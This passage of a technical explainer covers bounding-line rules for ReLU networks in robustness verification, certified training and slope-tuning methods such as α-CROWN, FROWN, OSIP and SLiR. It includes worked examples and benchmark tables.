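The results for DiffAI suggest that training can change how well a rule performs. Salman and colleagues provide clearer evidence. Besides the attack-trained MNIST network mentioned at the start, which has two hidden layers of 100 neurons, they trained one of the same size with Wong and Kolter's method, which raises the parallel rule's own bound during training. For pixel changes of up to 0.1, the two networks compare as follows:

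| Training | True error rate under attack | Limit from the triangle | Limit from the parallel rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against attacks | between 16.25% and 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Against the parallel bound | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

The parallel rule's limit is less than four percentage points above the true error rate on the second network, but at least 37 points above it on the first. The tighter limit came with slightly lower accuracy on unmodified images, where the second network's error rate was 4.09%, compared with 3.33% for the first.

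No choice of slopes can give a lower limit than the triangle, so the triangle's limit also bounds how much a better rule could help. A better rule could lower the parallel rule's limit by up to 9.75 points on the network trained against attacks, but by at most 1.08 points on the network trained against the parallel bound, where the choice of rule therefore makes little difference.

The gap widens again at larger perturbations. With pixel changes of up to 0.3, on a network trained for changes of that size, the parallel rule gave 66.85% and the triangle 60.17%. But that network already misclassified 39% of unmodified images.

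Zhu and colleagues turn the conditions for an exact bound into a training goal. They add two penalties to the usual training loss:

- The first is the difference between the certified margin and the network's real margin on the relaxation's worst-case input.
- The second measures how far each unstable neuron's z is from a point where the line in use touches the ReLU. That point is 0 for the parallel lower line, and l or u for the upper line.

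A neuron can satisfy the second penalty and remain unstable if its value on the worst-case input is in the right place.

Adding these penalties to Wong and Kolter's method lowered the certified error rate in every experiment. On networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the rate fell from 14.85% to 13.32% for changes of up to 0.1 (a relative reduction of 10.3%) and from 61.39% to 56.05% for changes of up to 0.3 (8.7%). Zhu and colleagues note that Salman and colleagues had achieved reductions of 5.9% and 10.0% on networks of the same size by replacing the parallel rule with the full triangle. The penalties, which change the network instead of the verifier, helped about as much without requiring a linear program to be solved for every neuron.

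### Why the tighter rule can train worse

The minimum-area rule usually gives better bounds on finished networks, so it is a natural choice for training too. Jovanović and colleagues tested this by training networks from scratch with several relaxations. They verified each network with the relaxation used to train it, which they found usually worked best. The table gives the share of images proved robust to pixel changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and 8/255 on SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

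| Bound used in training | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | FashionMNIST, fully connected | FashionMNIST, convolutional | SVHN, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 74.0% | 86.8% | 40.4% | 52.0% | 28.9% |
| Parallel | 64.2% | 69.8% | 35.0% | 34.0% | 24.5% |
| Minimum area | 57.3% | 70.2% | 30.2% | 31.5% | 23.4% |

Interval arithmetic gave the best result every time, although it is by far the loosest of the three on a network with ordinary training. The parallel rule beat the minimum-area rule in four of the five columns and was 0.4 points behind in the other. On CIFAR-10, training with the minimum-area rule ran out of memory, while the parallel rule reached 22.8% and interval arithmetic reached 29.0%.

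Jovanović and colleagues propose the explanation that training requires more of a bound than tightness. At each step, the training program computes how a tiny change in the weights would affect the bound, then moves the weights in the direction that improves it. This works poorly if the bound jumps, because the effect of a tiny change doesn't show whether a larger change would cause a jump.

Changing the weights changes l and u, and three of the four rules have a point where their lower line jumps as a result:

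- The minimum-area rule jumps at u = |l|, where it switches between slopes 0 and 1.
- The identity rule jumps at u = 0. Its lower line is z while the neuron is unstable and becomes 0 once the neuron is always off.
- The zero rule jumps at l = 0, where its lower line changes from 0 to z as the neuron becomes always on.

The parallel rule has no jump. Its slope s approaches 1 as l approaches 0 and approaches 0 as u approaches 0, so its lines match the exact ones when the neuron becomes stable. Jovanović and colleagues prove that the rule's final bounds are continuous in the weights.

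To test whether jumps really harm training, they deliberately loosened interval arithmetic in two ways. One version widened every interval by a fixed amount at both ends. The other widened each end by anything from zero up to that amount, with the extra width jumping as l or u changed. The second version was always tighter, and a setting controlled how frequent its jumps were. With a maximum widening of 2, the convolutional MNIST network gave these results, averaged over four runs:

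| Version | Share of images proved |
|---|---|
| Fixed widening, no jumps | 73.4% |
| Variable widening, jump frequency 1 | 78.3% |
| Variable widening, jump frequency 10 | 75.6% |
| Variable widening, jump frequency 100 | 68.0% |
| Variable widening, jump frequency 300 | 24.9% |
| Variable widening, jump frequency 1,000 | 11.3% |

The tighter version trained better when it had few jumps, but training failed altogether when it had many, since a network can reach about 11% accuracy on MNIST by giving every image the same label. The experiment shows that the harm from jumps can outweigh the benefit of tightness. It doesn't measure how much jumps harm the minimum-area rule, which has only one per neuron, although training a network with thousands of neurons can involve crossing many of them.

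Jumps can't explain why the parallel rule also loses to interval arithmetic. For this, Jovanović and colleagues point to a second property, which they call sensitivity. If the first layer's weights shift by an amount δ, interval arithmetic gives bounds made of straight pieces in δ. The upper slope s = u/(u − l) is a ratio of two quantities that both depend on δ, and back-substitution multiplies and adds such ratios from layer to layer. The result is a ratio of polynomials whose degree can be as high as

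2 · 3^(H−1) · M^H

for H hidden layers of M neurons each. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons, this comes to 60,000. The formula is a worst-case limit and not a measurement, but a function of this kind can have many local peaks where training gets stuck. The limit is the same for the parallel and minimum-area rules because both use the same upper line. That leaves the jumps as the more likely cause of the difference between them.

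The identity rule avoids the minimum-area rule's jump at u = |l|, but it introduces another at u = 0 and trained worse than the minimum-area rule. Using the line z even for neurons that are always off removes both jumps, but it makes the bounds much looser, and it also trained worse than the minimum-area rule. None of the variants that Jovanović and colleagues tried did better than interval arithmetic.

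Using the minimum-area rule for only part of the training has worked better. CROWN-IBP takes all the pre-activation bounds from interval arithmetic and applies minimum-area lines only in the final back-substitution. Training with these bounds throughout proved 75.4% of images on the convolutional MNIST network, compared with 70.2% for the full minimum-area rule and 86.8% for interval arithmetic. The complete CROWN-IBP method starts with these bounds, then switches to interval arithmetic. On a larger MNIST network, with pixel changes of up to 0.3, Zhu and colleagues list a certified error rate of 7.01% for this method and 8.05% for interval arithmetic alone. Adding their second penalty to the first stage lowered the 7.01% to 6.64%.

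## Choosing each slope for the output being bounded

A verifier can treat the lower slopes α as unknowns, rather than computing them from l and u, and search for the values that give the highest lower bound on the current objective. Every slope from 0 to 1 is valid, so the search produces a valid bound at every step. The verifier can stop as soon as the bound becomes positive, or when time runs out.

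### With one hidden layer, the bound is concave in the slopes

In a network with one hidden layer, the pre-activation bounds don't depend on any slope. If the output yⱼ of unstable neuron j has a positive coefficient cⱼ in the objective, back-substitution replaces cⱼyⱼ with cⱼαⱼzⱼ. No other terms contain these slopes, so at any fixed input x the resulting expression is linear in them. For example, raising αⱼ by 0.1 changes the expression by 0.1cⱼzⱼ(x).

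The certified bound B is the minimum of this formula over the box. For each fixed input, the formula is linear in the slopes, so B is a minimum of linear functions and is therefore concave in the slopes. We can check this with two settings of the slopes and the setting halfway between them. At the input that minimizes the formula for the halfway setting, the formula equals the average of its values under the other two settings. Each of those values is at least B for its setting, so B at the halfway setting is at least the average of B at the other two.

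Concavity ensures that a setting no small change improves is the best setting overall, so the search can't get stuck at a worse one. The best slope can still lie between 0 and 1, because a concave function can peak anywhere in the range. The area between the lines is linear in α, so an endpoint always minimises it.

Here is an example with two inputs between −1 and 1 and two unstable neurons:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ + ½ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ + ½.

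Both z₁ and z₂ range over [−1.5, 2.5]. The objective is F = y₁ + y₂ − x₁ + ½x₂, with always-on neurons carrying the inputs forward. Substituting the lower lines gives

F ≥ (α₁ + α₂ − 1)x₁ + (α₁ − α₂ + ½)x₂ + ½(α₁ + α₂),

and the minimum over the box is

B = ½(α₁ + α₂) − |α₁ + α₂ − 1| − |α₁ − α₂ + ½|.

| Choice | α₁ | α₂ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Identity, and minimum area | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
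| Parallel | 0.625 | 0.625 | −0.125 |
| Best combination of 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Best slopes | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The true minimum of F is 0.5, at x₁ = −½ and x₂ = 0, so the best slopes give an exact bound. None of the fixed rules proves that F is positive.

Trying the three fixed rules and keeping the highest bound gives −0.125 here. Trying every combination of slopes 0 and 1 raises the bound to exactly 0, which still isn't enough. This search is also impractical in a real network, where k unstable neurons have 2ᵏ combinations. A gradient method avoids the enumeration and can also use slopes between 0 and 1.

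### One gradient step

If the formula reaches its minimum at a single corner of the box, the derivative of B with respect to αⱼ is cⱼzⱼ, with zⱼ evaluated at that corner. The search should therefore raise the slope of a neuron that is on at that corner and lower the slope of one that is off.

In the example, start from the minimum-area slopes, α₁ = α₂ = 1. The coefficients of x₁ and x₂ are then 1 and ½, so the worst corner is x₁ = x₂ = −1. There z₁ = −1.5 and z₂ = 0.5, which are also the two components of the gradient. A step of size ½ gives

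α₁ = 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and α₂ = 1 + 0.25 = 1.25.

The second value is outside the permitted range, so the verifier lowers it to 1. This correction is the "projection" in projected gradient ascent. The bound rises from −0.5 to 0.125 after one step, which completes the proof.

A second step shows why the step size matters. The worst corner has moved to x₁ = −1, x₂ = 1, where the gradient is (0.5, −1.5). Another step of size ½ overshoots and lowers the bound to −0.625, while a step of size ¼ raises it to 0.25. Programs therefore shrink the steps over time and keep the best result. By default, auto_LiRPA starts with a step-size setting of 0.5, multiplies it by 0.98 after each iteration and keeps the slopes from the best iteration. Its default optimiser, Adam, also scales each slope's step according to that slope's recent gradients.

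### What changes with more layers

With a second hidden layer, the bound contains products of slopes. In DeepPoly's example network, the lower bound on the margin is 1 − 2αα₃, where α is the shared slope in the first layer and α₃ is the slope at y₃. This bound is 1 at α = 0, α₃ = 1 and at α = 1, α₃ = 0, but ½ halfway between those two points, so it is not concave in the slopes.

Two further effects complicate the search. An early neuron's coefficient depends on the later slopes, so its sign can change during the search, and the sign rule then switches the neuron to its other line. The early slopes also help set l and u in later layers, which changes the upper lines there. *Fastened CROWN* (Lyu, Ko and colleagues, 2019) proves that the search is in general not convex for networks with more than two layers, counting the output layer.

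Gradient ascent still works in many such cases. In DeepPoly's network, CROWN's tie-breaking rule sets every slope to 1 and gives a lower bound of −1 on the margin, which is too low to verify the property. The bound's derivative with respect to α₃ is −2 there, so one step of size ½ reduces α₃ to 0 and raises the bound to 1, the exact minimum of the margin.

### OSIP: tuning one layer to tighten the next

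*OSIP* (Hashemi, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2021) tunes slopes without using the final objective. Its verifier works forward through the network. At each ReLU layer, it searches for one set of slopes that maximises the sum of the lower bounds on the next layer's neurons and another that minimises the sum of the upper bounds. It uses these two sets in all later calculations and doesn't revisit earlier layers.

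To save time, the sum covers only a few neurons. The verifier computes rough bounds with minimum-area slopes and selects the neurons whose bounds are loosest. Four neurons per layer were enough on fully connected networks, and the convolutional ones used 200.

The optimisation problem in the paper goes back only one layer and lets each ReLU's input vary independently between l and u. A positive weight w then contributes wαl to a lower bound. Since l is negative, slope 0 would always be best, as it is in the paper's worked example. But OSIP's measured bounds differ from the zero rule's, so this problem can't be the whole method, and the program presumably substitutes further back.

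The experiments compare OSIP with all four rules on the same networks, so they also give direct results for the zero and identity rules. The first five rows are MNIST networks. Each pixel can change by up to 0.02 on the fully connected networks, 0.1 on the smaller convolutional network and 0.3 on the larger one. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions.

| Network | Cases | Zero | Identity | Parallel | Minimum area | OSIP |
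|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 2 layers | 25 | 13 | 1 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Fully connected, 4 layers | 25 | 17 | 3 | 17 | 21 | 21 |
| Fully connected, 6 layers | 25 | 8 | 0 | 15 | 18 | 17 |
| Convolutional, smaller | 100 | 72 | 16 | 81 | 89 | 88 |
| Convolutional, larger | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 3 |

OSIP gave the narrowest average output ranges in every row. On the four-layer network, for example, its average width was 0.32, compared with 0.99 for the minimum-area rule. But the minimum-area rule proved more cases in three rows and OSIP in only two. This is likely because OSIP's slopes narrow the ranges of individual neurons, while a robustness proof depends on the difference between two outputs.

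The identity rule did far worse here than in the experiment by Jovanović and colleagues, where it was only slightly looser than the minimum-area rule. The zero rule produced far fewer proofs than the minimum-area rule, but it gave narrower output ranges on ACAS Xu and on two of the fully connected networks at a larger perturbation of 0.05.

Tuning took about 10 to 15 seconds per case on the fully connected networks in the table, compared with 0.15 seconds or less for a fixed rule. Hashemi and colleagues also ran OSIP on a traffic-sign classifier with 290,304 ReLUs, using ten images. For changes of up to 0.001, OSIP verified nine images at about 18.6 hours each, and DeepPoly verified five at about 2.7 hours each. The two verifiers also handled max-pooling differently, so the slopes may not explain the whole gap.

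### FROWN: separate lines for every bound

Lyu and colleagues prove that when each neuron has exactly one upper and one lower line, a linear programming solver can't find a better bound than CROWN does, provided both use the same lines and every calculation uses the same pair of lines at a given neuron. They call this last condition self-consistency.

This is because the linear program minimizes the objective while letting each y lie anywhere between its two lines. At the minimum, each y lies on one of those lines, the same one the sign rule selects. The program also requires every z to stay between l and u. This requirement excludes nothing new if the same lines produced those limits, but if different lines did, it can exclude the point where back-substitution finds its minimum. Lyu and colleagues observed different bounds from the two methods when self-consistency failed.

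FROWN deliberately gives up self-consistency. It uses a separate set of lines for all the earlier layers when computing each bound on each neuron, and adjusts them with projected gradient steps to tighten that bound. At an unstable ReLU, the upper line stays fixed and the lower line's slope can vary between 0 and 1. FROWN tunes each hidden layer's bounds for their own tightness before using them to bound the next layer.

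This takes a lot of computation because every neuron needs two searches of its own. For networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, FROWN tunes neurons in groups, which saves time but can loosen the bounds.

Lyu and colleagues compared FROWN with plain CROWN and with a linear program that keeps both of the triangle's lower lines. The table gives the increase in average certified radius over CROWN on ReLU networks, with the radius measured by the largest change to any input. The motor networks diagnose faults in electric drives.

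| Network (layers × neurons) | Gain, FROWN | Gain, linear program | Time, FROWN | Time, linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor, 4 × 20 | 11.3% | 12.4% | 0.35 s | 0.96 s |
| Motor, 12 × 20 | 25.1% | 37.3% | 4.4 s | 9.5 s |
| MNIST, 5 × 20 | 6.5% | 9.9% | 1.3 s | 11.9 s |
| MNIST, 20 × 20 | 30.8% | 33.8% | 43 s | 199 s |
| MNIST, 5 × 100 | 5.9% | 6.6% | 10 s | 446 s |
| MNIST, 7 × 100 | 7.1% | no result | 45 s | over 10,000 s |

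FROWN gets most of the linear program's gain, and its speed advantage grows as networks get wider. Tuning helps more in deeper networks, a pattern that also appeared in the comparison between the parallel and minimum-area rules.

On the much wider CIFAR-10 networks, the gains were smaller, at 4.1% with four layers, 1.0% with six and 8.8% with eight. When perturbations were measured by Euclidean length, the average radius on the six-layer network fell by 0.6%. A program can prevent such losses at any given perturbation size by keeping the better of the starting bound and the tuned one.

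### α-CROWN: tuning through the whole calculation

α-CROWN, published in 2021, also uses projected gradient ascent, but it treats the complete bound calculation as one differentiable function of the slopes. LeCates and Wu describe how their tool Luna does this:

1. Interval arithmetic gives first limits on every neuron and identifies the unstable ones.
2. A full CROWN pass computes tighter limits and records the minimum-area slopes as starting values.
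3. Luna computes the output bounds again with the current slopes. It then differentiates the sum of the lower bounds with respect to every slope at once.
4. It takes a step uphill, cuts any slope outside the range back to 0 or 1, reduces the step size and returns to step 3.

Upper bounds get a separate search with separate slopes, because the same neuron may need different values in the two directions.

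Luna also keeps separate slopes for each layer whose limits it computes, and it tunes them all together. No term in the sum directly rewards tighter hidden-layer limits, so the slopes used to compute those limits receive a gradient only because the limits affect the output bounds. LeCates and Wu considered adding such a term but decided against it, because it could conflict with the output bound and would need its own weighting.

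The search can then loosen a hidden neuron's limits if this improves the output's bound in the short run, and the looser limits can make more neurons unstable later. To prevent this, Luna always uses the tightest limit found so far. An ordinary cutoff would remove the gradient whenever the stored limit was tighter than the new one, so the search could never correct the slopes that produced the new limit. Luna therefore computes the gradient as if there were no cutoff.

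auto_LiRPA's defaults are cheaper. It computes the hidden-layer limits once, holds them fixed and tunes only the slopes in the final calculation. A user can switch on tuning for the earlier limits too, but memory then becomes a problem. Suppose two consecutive hidden layers have 2,048 neurons each and all the neurons in the first are unstable. Giving every neuron in the second layer its own slopes takes 2,048 × 2,048, or about 4.2 million, for the lower limits alone. The library has an option to share one set among all the neurons in a layer, which its manual recommends for very large models and describes as slightly looser.

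Sharing a slope does more harm when the objectives conflict. In the earlier example of two rival classes, the margins' bounds were ½ − α and ½ − 2(1 − α). Their sum is α − 1, so maximising it gives α = 1, which proves the second margin positive but leaves the first margin's bound at −½.

| | OSIP | FROWN | α-CROWN in Luna | α-CROWN in auto_LiRPA, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the slopes tighten | selected neurons in the next layer | each neuron's own bound | the output bounds | the output bounds |
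| Earlier layers' limits | tuned once, layer by layer | tuned once, layer by layer | tuned again at every step | fixed after one CROWN pass |

### Speed and gains in recent tools

Each α-CROWN step repeats the bound calculation and differentiates it. LeCates and Wu timed 20 steps in Luna and auto_LiRPA on image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. On an A100 GPU, Luna averaged 13 seconds per case and auto_LiRPA averaged 25. On CPUs with a 300-second limit, Luna finished 170 of the 200 cases and auto_LiRPA finished 100.

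Across 11 benchmark sets from the 2025 VNN-COMP competition, Luna and auto_LiRPA gave almost the same bounds. The largest difference was on a set of networks that approximate controllers, where Luna's output range was about 10% narrower on average. LeCates and Wu attribute the differences to design choices such as tuning the earlier limits and never letting them loosen. If auto_LiRPA ran with its default of fixed earlier limits, then tuning those limits tightened the output bounds little or not at all on most of these benchmarks.

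Kern and colleagues report results before and after tuning, but for smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. Their tool, SLiR, starts from the bounding lines with the least area between them. A smooth function may have no simple formula for these lines, so SLiR finds them with 100 gradient steps, then takes 20 more to tune them for each output bound.

| Network and activation | Proved at the start | Proved after tuning |
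|---|---|---|
| Fully connected MNIST, ELU | 62 | 64 |
| Convolutional MNIST, GELU | 72 | 75 |
| Convolutional MNIST, LogLog | 23 | 32 |
| Convolutional MNIST, Swish | 76 | 76 |
| Convolutional CIFAR-10, GELU | 20 | 21 |
| Convolutional CIFAR-10, LogLog | 26 | 28 |

Each row covers at most 100 images. ELU is the closest of these functions to a ReLU, since it also equals z for positive z. For ELU, tuning proved two more images but increased the total time from 200 to 4,730 seconds. Across all six activation functions that Kern and colleagues tested on the convolutional networks, tuning added 27 proofs on MNIST and five on CIFAR-10. They suggest that tuning helped more on MNIST because the neurons had wider input ranges, which left more room for choosing slopes.

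How a program updates the slopes can matter as much as whether it tunes them. SLiR writes each slope as a smooth function of an unrestricted variable and updates that variable, instead of cutting slopes back to the permitted range. On the LogLog MNIST network, tuning added nine proofs with this method, but only one when Kern and colleagues adjusted the slopes directly.

### Whether the starting rule changes the final bound

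With one hidden layer, the starting rule affects only how long the search takes, because a concave function has no inferior peaks. In deeper networks the search can end in different places. Let z lie in [−2, 1], let y = ReLU(z), and let a second-layer neuron compute r = ReLU(y − 0.6). The objective is

r − z + 0.8,

whose true minimum is 0.2. With lower slopes α₁ and α₂, the formula is (α₁α₂ − 1)z − 0.6α₂ + 0.8. Its minimum is at z = 1, which gives

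B = α₁α₂ − 0.6α₂ − 0.2.

The minimum-area rule sets both slopes to 0 because |l| is larger than u at both neurons, which gives a bound of −0.2. The derivative with respect to α₁ is α₂, which is 0, and the derivative with respect to α₂ is α₁ − 0.6, which is negative. Neither slope moves, so the search never improves on −0.2. If the search starts from the identity rule, it has the exact bound of 0.2 immediately.

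When a later neuron's slope is 0, the earlier neuron drops out of the formula and its slope receives no gradient. The minimum-area rule can cause this because it gives slope 0 to every unstable neuron with |l| > u. In a large network, though, an early neuron usually affects the objective through many later neurons, and some of them will still pass a gradient back. If time allows, a verifier can search from two starting points and keep the better bound.

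Experimental evidence on the effect of the starting point is limited. On a sigmoid network, α-CROWN started with 27 proofs and SLiR's more exact version with 29, and both finished with 33. On the Swish MNIST network, α-CROWN went from 34 to 47, while SLiR started with 76. The tools also differ in which bounding lines they can reach, so the comparison doesn't isolate the starting point. LeCates and Wu found that Luna and auto_LiRPA reached different local optima in some ACAS Xu cases, even though both started from minimum-area slopes and took 20 steps.

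### What the fixed rules are still used for

Alongside these methods, the minimum-area rule mainly supplies the starting slopes. auto_LiRPA does this with one CROWN pass, so the search starts from a bound that is often already good enough. According to its manual, users should select the "adaptive" option when they want optimised slopes.

A single pass is also attractive when a verifier must bound very many subproblems. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes a verifier that makes one forward pass with minimum-area lines and starts splitting the problem only if this fails. Taking 20 times as long on each subproblem would save time overall only if the tighter bounds avoided enough splits.

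Even one pass can be slow on the largest networks. DeepPoly took 2.7 hours per image on the traffic-sign classifier, so a search that repeated the calculation 20 times would take more than two days per image.

### The limit on what slopes can achieve

If l and u are fixed at every neuron, no choice of slopes can give a tighter bound than the triangle's linear program. Any single lower line lets in points that the triangle excludes, so the linear program minimises the objective over a smaller set and its minimum can't be lower.

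The best slopes still match the linear program's bound, because each slope is the share of weight that the program's dual puts on y ≥ z rather than y ≥ 0. The dual is concave in the weights themselves, so a linear programming solver would find 0.2 in the last example from any starting point. Dividing the weights by their total to get α introduces the products and the dead ends.

A search that also tightens l and u can beat a linear program that keeps their old values, because the triangles shrink. It can't beat a verifier that solves the triangle's linear program for every neuron in turn, as Salman and colleagues did. FROWN's radii should therefore never exceed the linear program's on a ReLU network, but they did in one case, on the MNIST network with five layers of 20 neurons and changes measured by Euclidean length. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the linear program sometimes did worse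 even than plain CROWN because the solver may have stopped short of the optimum or the random choice of samples may have caused fluctuations. Either explanation could also apply here.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* gets past the limit with a convex relaxation of one neuron, by considering all the inputs that feed into z instead of z alone. Constraints that cover several neurons together can also get past it. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) argues, contrary to these results, that any tighter method must use each ReLU's on-or-off variable explicitly, as branching does. For perturbations limited by Euclidean length, *SDP-CROWN* (2025) gives linear bounds that can be tighter than those from ordinary back-substitution by a factor of up to √n, where n is the number of inputs to the ReLU layer.
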